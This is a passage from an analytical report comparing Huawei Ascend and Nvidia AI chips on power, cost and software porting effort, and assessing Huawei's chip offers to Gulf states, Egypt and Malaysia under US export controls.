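Training is mostly limited by how fast the chips do arithmetic, so the first two rows of the table apply. To finish a training run on the same date, a developer using Chinese chips needs roughly four times as much power as one using GB300s, or five to twelve times as much as one using Rubins, depending on how much of the training can be done with 8-bit numbers.

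Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, similarly estimates that the 2,008 Ascend chips Huawei offered Egypt would match roughly a few hundred top Nvidia processors for training. If all the chips were 950DTs, they would match about 390 GB300s or 240 Rubins in 16-bit arithmetic.

Inference has two stages. Reading the user's request, called prefill, takes a lot of arithmetic, while writing the answer, called decode, often depends more on memory speed. In Spheron's example of a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each, a chip with a memory speed of 1.4 terabytes per second can read the model 20 times a second, and a chip with 8 terabytes per second can read it 114 times. By the same calculation, a 950DT can read it 57 times a second and a Rubin 274 times.

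Huawei's power penalty is therefore smallest in decode, at about 1.5 times the GB300's power and three times Rubin's. The 950DT's smaller memory partly offsets this. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each fits on four GB300s but needs eleven 950DTs, before storing any data from users' conversations.

Actual measurements are scarce. Tom's Hardware describes a paper on CloudMatrix in which the system produced 1.29 tokens per second for each trillion operations per second of its rated speed. The paper rates this as more efficient than Nvidia chips running a popular inference program. If so, Huawei's chips can use about as much of their rated speed as Nvidia's, at least when engineers have tuned the software for one well-known model. The comparison is per unit of rated speed, so it doesn't measure electricity use.

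In a newer claim, the Chinese AI company MiniMax reports that its M4 model gets 1,589 tokens per second from each Huawei Ascend 950DT, as many as other companies' models get from a GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). Because the models are different, the result largely reflects M4 rather than the chip. The GB300's memory is twice as fast, so a model that reads half as much data for each token would run about as fast on a 950DT as an ordinary one does on a GB300. M4 also moves some of its working data to solid-state drives to save memory. A Gulf operator could benefit from M4's efficiency if its customers wanted the model, but M4 would presumably run faster still on a GB300.

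The number of tokens per chip also depends on how long each user will wait. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* explain that an operator can raise a chip's output by serving more people at once, but each person then gets an answer more slowly. A fair comparison should use the same model and the same speed per user. It should also state when the chips were tested, because software for a new model improves quickly. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a hundredfold improvement within 26 days.

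Some published comparisons are calculated from chip specifications instead of measured. BestHub's *DeepSeek‑V4 Inference Cost Showdown* is most likely one of them, although it calls its figures a real-world benchmark. It lists prefill speeds of 70,700 tokens per second for an H100, 35,700 for a 950PR and 28,600 for a 910C. Dividing each by the chip's rated speed gives almost exactly the same answer, 35.7, and real tests of three different chips would hardly ever agree so closely.

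The cloud company CoreWeave ran the model DeepSeek R1 on real Rubin and Blackwell systems and reports ten times as many tokens per megawatt on Rubin. CoreWeave rents out these machines, so it has an interest in a good result. The specifications suggest a gain of only two to three times for work limited by memory or 8-bit arithmetic. The rest presumably comes from faster links, lower-precision numbers, better software and testing at a speed that suits Rubin. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia claims a gain of 10 to 30 times over the GB300 on another model. If gains like these hold up in ordinary use, the table above greatly understates Huawei's penalty for inference.

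### What the hardware costs

Huawei's chips are much cheaper than Nvidia's, but they are also less powerful. The only dollar price for the 950PR, $13,700 a card, comes from BestHub, whose benchmark is doubtful, so it is a rough guide at best. If the 950PR is as fast as the 950DT, which uses the same die, that is about $28,000 per petaflop at 16 bits and $15,000 at 8 bits. An H200, at an assumed price of $30,000, costs about $30,000 and $15,000 per petaflop. The 910C is cheaper for 16-bit work, at $21,000 per petaflop, based on a board price of more than 110,000 yuan (about $16,500).

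Rental prices for newer chips follow a similar pattern. BestHub lists the 950PR at $1.20 an hour, or about $1.30 per petaflop at 8 bits. SemiAnalysis puts the retail price of a GB300 at $5 an hour, or $1 per petaflop. A very large cloud company that owns its GB300s pays $2.31 an hour including power, space and financing, or 46 cents per petaflop.

At SemiAnalysis's ownership cost, 100 megawatts of GB300s, or 47,000 chips, would cost a Gulf buyer about $950 million a year. Getting the same amount of 16-bit arithmetic from 950DTs would take 243,000 of them. If they cost as much as a 950PR and last five years, the chips alone would come to $665 million a year. Buildings for 380 megawatts, at $10 million per megawatt spread over 15 years, would add about $250 million, and electricity would add $166 million, for a rough total of $1.08 billion a year.

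That comes to $1.08 billion a year, excluding servers, switches and interest, which the Nvidia figure includes. The 950DT almost certainly also costs more than the 950PR, because its memory is faster and scarcer. So Huawei's option would probably cost a good deal more than Nvidia's, but a rich buyer could afford it. Electricity is the smallest of the three items. A subsidy from Beijing on the chips would help the buyer more than free power would.

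The cost and power demand look much worse in a comparison with Rubin at 8 bits. The 762,000 950DTs would cost over $10 billion at the 950PR's price and need nearly 1.2 gigawatts of data center capacity.

### Whether a Gulf site could absorb the penalty

Patel and colleagues argue that Huawei designed CloudMatrix for a country with plenty of electricity and a shortage of good chips. Since 2011, China has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid, so a system that wastes power suits it well. Huawei seems to think the Gulf might be similar, judging by its *Showcasing AI-Driven Grid Transformation* (2026), which describes a display of the Atlas 950 at a regional power conference in Muscat in November.

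Gulf electricity is cheap, but a data centre can use only as much as its grid connection and buildings allow. Humain's October 2026 plan, for example, provides 84 megawatts for about 6,000 Blackwell chips and 21,000 Rubins. To match that plan's 16-bit performance with 950DTs, Humain would need about 320 megawatts, or two thirds of the combined capacity of all data centres in Saudi Arabia in early 2026. Matching its 8-bit performance would take 680 megawatts, which is more than the whole country had.

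If Humain were limited to 84 megawatts, it could run about 54,000 950DTs. They would provide about a quarter of the planned computing power at 16 bits and an eighth at 8 bits. A tenant paying for computing power would pay proportionally less, but Humain would still owe the same for the land, the building and the grid connection. The lost income would hurt Humain much more than the electricity bill.

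The constraint would ease over time. Humain has already borrowed for grid connections that could one day serve a gigawatt, so it can afford to connect a few hundred more megawatts. But the substations, power lines and halls take years to build. Chips lose much of their value in that time, and a buyer that turns to Huawei because the US refused it chips is probably already behind schedule. The UAE would have more room on its 5-gigawatt campus if it gave up space reserved for American companies.

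Cooling makes the power problem worse. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site that uses four times the power has four times the heat to remove. Nvidia says its Rubin systems accept cooling water at 45°C. When the outside air is cooler than that, as it is for much of the year even in Riyadh, fans and radiators can do most of the cooling. On the hottest afternoons the operator has to run chillers, which use a lot of electricity just when demand for air conditioning peaks.

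The Atlas 950 uses both liquid and air cooling, so some of its heat goes into the air of the hall. The operator has to keep that air within Huawei's specified operating range of 5 to 40°C, even when it is hotter outside. Gulf data centres do this routinely, but it adds to the power and equipment that a Huawei cluster needs.

The penalty matters least for small projects. A ministry that wants 1,024 950DTs for its own use would need about 1.6 megawatts plus cooling. Many existing data centres could supply that, and the electricity would cost roughly half a million dollars a year more than with GB300s.

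### Whether the gap is widening

Nvidia's lead over Huawei in 16-bit arithmetic per watt has been widening. In 2025, the GB200 delivered 2.3 times as much as the 910C. The GB300 delivers 3.8 times as much as the 950DT, and Rubin delivers 5.1 times as much as the 950DT.

At 8 bits the trend is less steady. The 910C has no 8-bit floating-point arithmetic and must do the same work at 16 bits, which gave the GB200 a lead of about 4.6 times. The 950DT cut that lead to four times, and Rubin then raised it to twelve. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in performance per chip to reach about 17.5 times in 2027 and Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

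Huawei's own roadmap is more optimistic, with computing power doubling every year. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips has doubled every 1.43 years. If both rates held, Huawei would slowly catch up. But Huawei's latest generation was slower than its previous one at 16 bits, and Nvidia's 8-bit speed has just risen three and a half times in one step.

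Huawei has moved up the planned release of its next chip, the Ascend 960. In April, its slides (Huawei, 2026) listed the chip for the fourth quarter of 2027. By September the company was promising the 960DT, the version for training and decode, in the first quarter of that year. The 960DT should do about 2 petaflops at 8 bits, twice as many as the 950DT. If it used no more power than the 950DT, which is unlikely, Rubin's lead in 8-bit arithmetic per watt would fall from twelve times to between five and six.

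Huawei has a better chance of narrowing the gap in memory speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the memory speed of Nvidia's chips has doubled only about every 3.3 years, although Rubin's is 2.4 times the GB300's. Forrester lists 9.6 terabytes per second for the 960, half of Rubin's 19.2, whereas the 950DT has about a fifth of Rubin's speed. With the 960, a Gulf company that mostly wanted to run finished models could get a tolerable substitute from Huawei, if China can make enough fast memory. For training large models, the same company would still need several times as much power as with Nvidia's chips.

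## What changing from Nvidia to Chinese chips costs in software and engineering time

A chip gets near its rated speed only with software that uses its hardware efficiently, and developers have been writing that software for Nvidia's chips since 2007. A Gulf buyer that switched to Huawei could serve popular Chinese models such as DeepSeek's fairly easily, because Huawei and DeepSeek have already done most of the work of adapting them. Training its own large model would take a specialist team. The buyer would need OpenAI's cooperation to run OpenAI's models, however many engineers it hired.

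### The software between a model and a chip

Developers usually write a model in a framework such as PyTorch, where one line of code can multiply two large tables of numbers. The framework runs each operation through a kernel, a small program for a particular kind of chip. A compiler may first merge or reorder operations so that the chip reads its memory less often. Communication libraries move results between chips. Large projects also use a training framework, which divides a model among thousands of chips, or an inference engine such as vLLM, which serves many users' requests together.

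CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing and running kernels, and CANN is Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips. Huawei began releasing CANN as open source in August 2025 to attract developers, according to Shan and colleagues. Huawei also supplies an adapter for PyTorch, so a simple model may run on an Ascend chip after a few lines of code are changed. But it may run slowly, because the fastest versions of today's models rely on kernels written specifically for CUDA.

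### Moving a model from CUDA to CANN

Engineers first have to find the operations that CANN lacks or performs slowly and write new kernels for them. An Ascend chip has cube cores, which multiply matrices, and vector cores, which do most of the other arithmetic. The programmer has to cut the data into tiles that fit the chip's small internal memories, decide when to move each tile, and keep both kinds of core working at once. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that CANN handles tiles and internal memory differently from CUDA, so translating CUDA kernels mechanically isn't enough. Even a correct kernel can be slow, for example because an Ascend moves data less efficiently when the length of a row isn't a multiple of 512 bytes. *AscendCraft* (2026) points out that programmers also have far fewer public examples to copy from than they do for CUDA.

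Huawei's engineers had to rework much more than kernels to train their own 718-billion-parameter model, as *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts, on different chips. Exchanging tokens delayed the chips, so the engineers separated the traffic inside each server from the traffic between servers and ran both while the chips were computing. They also moved some data temporarily into the servers' ordinary memory and reassigned experts to different chips as the load changed.

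They even chose the model's shape to suit the hardware. In simulations of about 10,000 designs, one with 61 layers trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical 66-layer version. China Telecom also designed its Xing4 model around Ascend, according to *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026). A Gulf company that wants to move a finished model can't choose its design to suit the new chips.

Finally, engineers have to check the results, because two chips can round the same sum slightly differently, and a small error in one kernel may spoil a training run only weeks into it. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes how China Telecom and Huawei compared single operations and whole training runs across different hardware for an earlier family of models.

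Some of this work recurs with each new chip. The Ascend 950 has a new way of programming its vector cores, and engineers who want the extra speed have to convert older kernels piece by piece. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that the 950PR also comes in several variants with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. Such differences can break a kernel. *CANNBot-CAKE* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that Huawei's AI agents developed on an older Ascend with 48 vector cores. It failed 12 of 20 test cases on a chip with 40 until the agents fixed how it divided up memory.

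### How much of the rated speed Ascend delivers

Engineers judge a training system by its utilisation, the useful arithmetic it does as a share of its chips' theoretical maximum. Huawei's Pangu team started at 18.9% on about 4,000 Ascend chips and reached 30.0% on about 6,000. So each chip did almost 60% more useful work after the engineers improved the software.

*ForgeTrain* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the best comparison with Nvidia. The team trained the same one-billion-parameter model on two Ascend 910s and on two H100s. Huawei's standard training software reached 40.2% on the Ascends, and Nvidia's reached 48.5% on the H100s. The gap narrowed when the team had AI agents write new training software for each system.

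| Source | Model | Chips | Utilisation in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pangu Ultra MoE* | Pangu Ultra MoE, 718 billion parameters | About 6,000 Ascends | 30.0% |
| He and colleagues | MiniCPM5, 1 billion | 2 Ascend 910s | 40.2%, or 46.4% with AI-written software |
| He and colleagues | MiniCPM5, 1 billion | 32 Ascend 910s | 33.6%, or 37.0% with AI-written software |
| He and colleagues | MiniCPM5, 130 million | 2 Ascend 910s | 23.0%, or 30.6% with AI-written software |
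| He and colleagues | MiniCPM5, 1 billion | 2 H100s | 48.5%, or 50.8% with AI-written software |

If the gap between the standard programs held for large clusters of newer chips, a Huawei cluster would need about a fifth more chips and power than its rated speed suggests. Matching 100 megawatts of GB300s at 16-bit precision would then take about 460 megawatts of Huawei chips instead of 380.

But newer Nvidia chips are also hard to use fully. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports only 21% utilisation for training on Nvidia's B300. Each chip still does about 470 trillion useful operations per second at that rate, while an Ascend 910B, the chip the Pangu engineers modelled in their simulations, would do about 117 trillion at 30%. High utilisation on a slow chip is of little help to a buyer who is short of power or space.

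Engineers who ran inference for a large language model and a large model for images and text on 16 Ascend 910 cards got both working correctly, but only after patching the source code twelve times, switching off several features that improved speed and building extra systems to cope with recurring device faults. In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), they judge the hardware capable but call engineering cost "the dominant consideration".

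Shan and Patel have measured the 950PR's computing and memory performance, but only in small tests. The results help people who write kernels, but an operator can't use them to work out how many users a cluster can serve. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Tech Buzz China had to model the output of an Ascend fleet and then reduce the estimate to allow for network delays, hardware failures and uneven demand.

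### Failures in long training runs

Large training runs fail often on any hardware. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours.

Huawei claims its Ascend 950 cloud service can sustain a training run for 40 days and recover from a failure within ten minutes, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). TechNode doesn't give the number of chips or the failure rate. At Meta's failure rate, ten-minute recoveries would take up about 5% of the time. The total lost time would be higher, because a restarted run has to repeat any work since its last saved copy and may be slow at first. On the B300s in the Beam report, slow restarts lowered average utilisation from 21% to 18%, a loss of one seventh.

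There is little published evidence that training on Ascend chips is stable. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a training run on 128 Ascend 910Cs that completed all 800 steps without skipping any or producing invalid numbers. But the run covered at most 840 million tokens, while developers train large models from scratch on trillions.

### DeepSeek's move to Ascend

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips and couldn't complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers in its office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept working on Ascend for inference.

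Inference was working on Huawei's chips by the time DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026. AI Proem's *Part 2* says that DeepSeek had given Huawei, but not US chipmakers, early access to the model. The journalists Chow and Chen reported that hours after the release, Huawei engineers explained in a livestream how they had adapted CANN and the 950 chips to V4. Shan and colleagues found that only CUDA and CANN supported V4 properly on its first day, whereas only CUDA had done so for DeepSeek's previous generation of models. AMD, whose chips are far better than Huawei's, needed weeks of work on kernels to catch up.

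Progress in training is less clear. Huawei said its chips did part of the training for V4-Flash, the smaller version, but DeepSeek didn't disclose which chips it used. According to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, the Shenzhen government announced in June that 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had post-trained the full 1.6-trillion-parameter model. Post-training refines a model that already works, and takes much less computing than training one from scratch. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, noted at the time that Chinese chipmakers were doing well in inference but still struggling with training.

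On 30 September DeepSeek published Huawei Ascend versions of several of its kernel libraries. Shan and Patel now expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's software by 2028, or even 2027.

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend chips were already handling large volumes of live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. It also published the code it uses to run them, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported. *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the average request was 98,440 tokens long and that half the answers started within 277 milliseconds. Each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second, faster than anyone can read.

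The quick start depends heavily on reuse. DeepSeek had already processed and stored 97.2% of the input, so the average request contained only about 2,800 new tokens. Each 950DT can process 26,030 new tokens a second, so one chip would need almost four seconds to process an average request from scratch. A Gulf operator whose customers kept uploading new documents would benefit much less from reuse.

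DeepSeek ranks this service among the best in the world for speed and economy, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*. The figures are DeepSeek's own, for a model and software that its engineers tuned. Even so, live traffic is better evidence than a demonstration, because a company that served its customers badly would lose them.

### Other models trained on Chinese chips

Other Chinese companies have trained large models from scratch on domestic chips. China Telecom's TeleChat3 models, trained on Ascend, range from 105 billion to more than a trillion parameters. The company then trained Xing4 on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released the 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat-2.0 in June 2026. *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) compares its size to DeepSeek's flagship. LongCat-2.0 beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding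 tests, according to *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Changing from Huawei to another Chinese supplier, such as Hygon, means porting the software again. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image generator trained on 224 Hygon accelerators. Its developers had to patch individual operations and check the training calculations from end to end.

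Training a large model on Chinese chips is possible, but the companies that have done it are large, employ many engineers and could often get direct help from Huawei, which co-wrote the TeleChat3 report.

### Whether AI can do the porting

AI coding tools were poor at writing Ascend kernels until recently, probably because their models were trained on so little Ascend code. Pan and colleagues cite tests in which models got at most 2.1% of Ascend kernels right on the first try, compared with 44 to 53% of CUDA kernels.

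Tools that let the AI test its work and look up Ascend documentation do much better. In July, *AgenticCANN* (2026) reported success rates of 90 to 100% for simple operations and 56% for fused ones, which combine several steps. By October, Huawei's CAKE system had produced working kernels for all 53 operations in a benchmark on the 950PR. They passed 98.3% of the hidden tests and ran a third faster than the baseline on average. These results count only the best attempt at each operation, so a single run would do worse. Fifteen of the 53 kernels failed at least one hidden test, and a company would have to find and fix such errors before relying on the code.

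The agents can also write whole training systems. He and colleagues gave them Huawei's software as a reference, and the agents' versions overtook the originals after three to five rounds of accepted changes. On Nvidia's H100s this took roughly 12 to 20 rounds, probably because Nvidia's software left less room for improvement. The one-billion-parameter model trained about as well with the new software, averaging 38.2 on eight tests instead of 38.9. A buyer without access to American AI could do some of this too, since the agent for the smallest Ascend model was the Chinese GLM-5.2.

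He and colleagues tested models of at most a billion parameters on at most 32 Ascend chips. Network problems and hardware failures get much worse with thousands of chips, and an AI agent needs time on a cluster that size to find them. AI has already greatly reduced the work of writing kernels, but a Gulf company would still need experienced people to get a large cluster running.

### Engineers, tenants and mixed fleets in the Gulf

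Salaries would be a small part of the cost. If a Gulf operator hired 50 specialists at $500,000 a year each to run the Huawei equivalent of 100 megawatts of GB300s, they would cost $25 million a year, less than 3% of the $1.08 billion estimated earlier for that cluster. Poor software would cost far more. If training ran at 18.9% utilisation, as the Pangu team's did at first, instead of 30%, the operator would lose computing worth about $400 million a year.

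Engineers with CANN experience would be harder to find than to pay, since most of them presumably work in China. G42 has some experience of leaving CUDA, because it trained its Arabic model Jais on Cerebras machines in 2023. But Cerebras engineers worked on that project, and a Gulf buyer of Ascend chips would probably depend on Huawei's engineers in the same way.

Porting costs more per chip for a small cluster, because a porting team costs much the same for a thousand chips as for a hundred thousand. At the rough price of a 950PR, 1,024 chips would cost a ministry about $14 million, or $2.8 million a year over five years. Ten engineers at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year. The ministry could avoid most of this engineering expense by choosing a model that Huawei already supports. DeepSeek's inference code is free to download, and Huawei has contributed a plug-in mechanism to vLLM,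 according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper.

The tenants are a bigger obstacle for G42 and Humain. OpenAI and xAI planned their Gulf sites around Nvidia's GB300s, and their models are secret, so nobody else can port them. They could do it themselves, since Anthropic already runs Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. But an American developer would have to pay for the work, let its engineers cooperate closely with Huawei and accept the legal risk to use a slower chip. It would be much more likely to rent somewhere else. US cloud companies have the same problem with each customer that brings its own CUDA programs.

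A Gulf operator could buy both kinds of chip and keep them apart, using Nvidia machines for American tenants and Ascends for Arabic chatbots and government services. It would need two sets of kernels, monitoring tools, spare parts and trained staff. It would also need more spare capacity, because a customer's CUDA job can't run on an idle Ascend when the Nvidia machines are full. Combining the two in a single training run would be harder, because their communication libraries differ and the faster chips would have to wait for the slower ones.

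## What Chinese firms have offered the Gulf and what accepting would risk

Huawei has been trying to sell Ascend chips abroad since at least 2025, but no Gulf buyer has announced a purchase. Its known offers have been for a few thousand chips at a time, which might suit a ministry but would add little to what G42 and Humain are planning. Accepting would be a large risk for either company, because BIS presumes that Huawei's chips break US export rules and could respond by cutting off the buyer's access to American chips.

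### Huawei's offers to the UAE and Saudi Arabia

In July 2025 Advisor Perspectives carried a Bloomberg report, based on about half a dozen anonymous sources, that Huawei had approached possible customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, offering its older Ascend 910B chip in quantities in the low thousands. Huawei wasn't prepared to export the better 910C because it had too few and wanted them for Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips. Foreign customers could use the 910C only by renting remote time on a CloudMatrix 384 system in China.

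Three thousand 910Bs have about as much computing power as 1,200 H100s, or fewer than 500 GB300s. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had just announced deals for well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips, so Huawei was barely competing for that business. It wanted foreign customers to try its chips while it worked on making more.

The Emiratis, including the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, weren't interested. The Saudis were more open, and one source described talks with the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency, as advanced. SDAIA declined to comment, saying the matter was outside its current scope. The talks don't seem to have led to a sale. More than a year later, *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* (Stan, 2026) reported that Huawei still hadn't completed a deal for these chips abroad.

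SDAIA had better reasons than G42 to consider the offer. A government agency can use a few thousand modest chips for its own services and doesn't have to please an American tenant. G42 had already promised to give up Chinese equipment, and its business plan depended on American partners.

### Malaysia's two attempts

Malaysia shows how quickly a government can change its mind about Huawei. In May 2025, the week after BIS published its warning about Ascend chips, a deputy minister announced that 3,000 of them would form the backbone of a national AI system by 2026. Within days the government was playing down its involvement, according to Fortune (2025). It now treated the system as a private project, and Huawei said it hadn't shipped any Ascend chips to Malaysia.

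Malaysia considered Huawei chips again in 2026. In September, Wang (2026) reported in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that the government was considering the 910C for a $494 million project to keep national data under domestic control. The state-linked operator Telekom Malaysia manages the project, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. The reports gave no number of chips, and the government hadn't chosen a supplier. At the Chinese price of about $16,500 per 910C, half the budget would buy about 15,000 chips, five times as many as in the first plan.

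The attraction of Huawei's chips is their price. Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) says Huawei was offering steep discounts during a global memory shortage that could last until 2030. It's less clear where the chips would come from, since Huawei's 910C had sold out in China the month before.

US rules have also changed since September. Under the November 2026 rule, Telekom Malaysia needs US permission to get Nvidia's best chips, so buying from Huawei could now count against Malaysia's licence applications.

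### The bid in Egypt and what Cairo decided

Huawei's most detailed known offer is its bid for an Egyptian government tender, which Bloomberg revealed on 26 August 2026. Huawei proposed 1,408 chips from the Ascend 950 series for a cloud to train AI models. It would supply another 600 chips, either 950s or older 910Bs, for two inference clusters, and finish the project in 12 months. The training chips would fill 22 of Huawei's 64-chip cabinets and draw about 2.2 megawatts, about a hundredth of the power of Stargate UAE's first phase.

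Stan identifies the main chip in the offer as the 950DT, Huawei's newest. The offer was better than the one the Gulf got in 2025, when Huawei kept its best chip in China. Stan argues that a completed sale would prove that foreign buyers want the chips and that Huawei can now supply them.

The bid also included software. Huawei's partner was iFlytek, a Chinese AI company on the US Entity List since 2019. theCUBE Research's *Sovereignty just acquired a pyramid-shaped target* describes a 102-page proposal with applications such as using Egypt's national population database to help recognise people and vehicles. The paper's writer sells assessments of such bids, so he has a reason to stress the risks. But his argument about money is plausible. Egypt has more than $165 billion of foreign debt, and Huawei's offer was in a currency that Egypt could obtain more easily than dollars.

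Chinese state banks have offered credit to Huawei's customers before. theCUBE Research cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found more than $30 billion in credit lines, which analysts said let Huawei undercut its rivals by around 30%. Cheap loans would matter less to Abu Dhabi than to Cairo. Humain might find them more useful, since the Public Investment Fund wants its companies to rely less on state money.

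The US State Department responded by asking Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft to consider forming a rival consortium. It had little time because China's president, Xi Jinping, was due in Cairo on 1 September. MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei bids to supply Egypt with 2,008 AI chips* notes that the US had itself made American chips harder to buy by requiring approval for shipments to Egypt since 2023.

Egypt then announced a large data centre with American chips. Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, reports that Egypt's communications minister met a group of US data-centre developers after Xi left. On 8 September three companies signed agreements for an Nvidia-based centre (Williams, 2026, *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*). The African technology group Cassava will run it and handle the relationship with Nvidia. Vodafone's business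 arm will provide cloud services and bring in corporate customers, and the Egyptian company Elsewedy Electric will build it. None of the three is American, so this isn't the consortium the State Department had in mind, but Egypt's biggest AI project will still use American chips.

Lee puts the announced project at 200 megawatts and $1 billion, while Williams gives an initial capacity of 20 megawatts. At the price per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates for Stargate UAE, $1 billion would buy about 26 megawatts, including the chips. The $1 billion therefore probably pays for the first phase, and the 200 megawatts are probably a long-term target. Even 20 megawatts would support several times as much computing power as Huawei proposed.

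Egypt doesn't appear to have announced a winner for the tender Huawei bid on. It could still buy from both Huawei and Nvidia, because the tender was for government systems, while Vodafone is supposed to bring business customers to the Nvidia centre. But Egypt was moving closer to Nvidia in late September, when its communications ministry was preparing a memorandum of understanding with the company, as Whitehead (2026) reported in *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups*.

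In August Stan wrote that a sale to Egypt would be the first confirmed Ascend export. There is no public sign that Huawei has delivered a large order abroad since then. The table lists the known offers and plans to sell chips, converted to H100s as earlier.

| Date | Possible buyer | Chips | Equivalent in H100s | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Malaysia | 3,000 Ascends, model not stated | 1,200 to 2,300 | Government backed away within days |
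| Mid-2025 | UAE, including a state university | 910B, low thousands | 1,200 for 3,000 chips | No interest |
| Mid-2025 | Saudi Arabia, including SDAIA | 910B, low thousands | 1,200 for 3,000 chips | Talks, but no known sale |
| Mid-2025 | Thailand | 910B, low thousands | 1,200 for 3,000 chips | Unclear |
| August 2026 | Egypt | 1,408 of the 950 series, plus 600 more 950s or 910Bs | 900 to 1,000 | No known award; Egypt announced an Nvidia centre |
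| September 2026 | Malaysia | 910C, number not stated | – | No known decision |

### Renting Ascend chips over the internet

A Gulf customer can now use Huawei's newest chips without importing any. Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 service to customers outside China on 30 November 2026, two months after launching it in China, according to TechNode.

It's unclear whether any of the chips behind this service are in the Gulf, although Huawei has a cloud region (a group of data centres that serves one area) in Saudi Arabia. They are more likely to be in China. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that in mid-November Huawei and several Chinese partners opened a 950DT cluster specifically for foreign customers in Shantou, a city in southern China. TransMedia's *Brasil, Chile, México y Colombia los cuatro países para nuevas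 inversiones* (2026) describes the business model as "token export", in which foreign users send requests to Shantou and get the model's answers back.

The cluster cost 1 billion yuan, or about $150 million. At roughly $13,700 per 950PR, that would buy about 11,000 chips, equivalent to 5,500 H100s. The real number must be lower, because the money also paid for other equipment. So the first "export" cluster has at most about 6% of the computing power that Washington approved for Humain in November 2025, and Humain would have to share it with other customers around the world.

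Distance is a minor problem, because someone using a chatbot would barely notice the delay. Shantou is about 7,000 kilometres from Riyadh, and light travels through optical fibre at around 200,000 kilometres a second, so a request and its answer spend at least 70 milliseconds in transit, and perhaps twice that on real cable routes.

Renting suits Huawei because it can sell computing abroad while keeping its scarce chips. If a foreign customer leaves, Huawei can give the capacity to a Chinese one the next day. Renting also lets a Saudi software company try Chinese models cheaply before committing. But a ministry that has to keep its data in the country can't use a cluster in Shantou. G42 and Humain have a more basic problem, because they sell computing from their own data centres, and reselling capacity from China would leave those empty.

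Huawei may eventually put newer Ascends in its foreign data centres. Its head of cloud services in Latin America said the company was studying the idea, but he gave no timeline and said the 950 family was in the early stages of deployment even in China (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). By November, TransMedia was naming Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Colombia as places where Huawei planned data centres with the 950DT. Huawei could do the same in Riyadh. Saudi companies would then not have to own the chips, but Saudi customers would still be using them.

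### Which chips Chinese clouds use in the Gulf

Other Chinese cloud companies already operate in the region. Wilson Center's *Cloud Competition is Heating up in MENA and China Expands its Presence* lists Alibaba cloud regions in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. At a conference in September 2026, ByteDance's business cloud, BytePlus, announced that it would build its first physical infrastructure in the Middle East with the Saudi telecom operator Mobily. *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (Warner, 2026) reports that Tencent announced an investment in the kingdom at the same conference.

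It isn't publicly clear which accelerators these clouds use, but US rules leave them few good options. The licence requirement for companies based in China still applies when they operate in the Gulf, and it also covers servers containing the chips, as BIS confirmed in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026). Alibaba could still be using chips it imported before the 2023 rule or weaker ones that BIS doesn't control, and it could also send demanding requests to data centres elsewhere. None of these would let it offer Gulf customers a large cluster of current Nvidia chips.

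Using a local partner wouldn't avoid US export controls. If Mobily bought the Nvidia machines and let BytePlus run them, the seller would still need a US licence, as it would for any Saudi buyer. If the machines had more computing power than about 758 H100s, the November 2026 rule on renting to Chinese companies would probably apply too.

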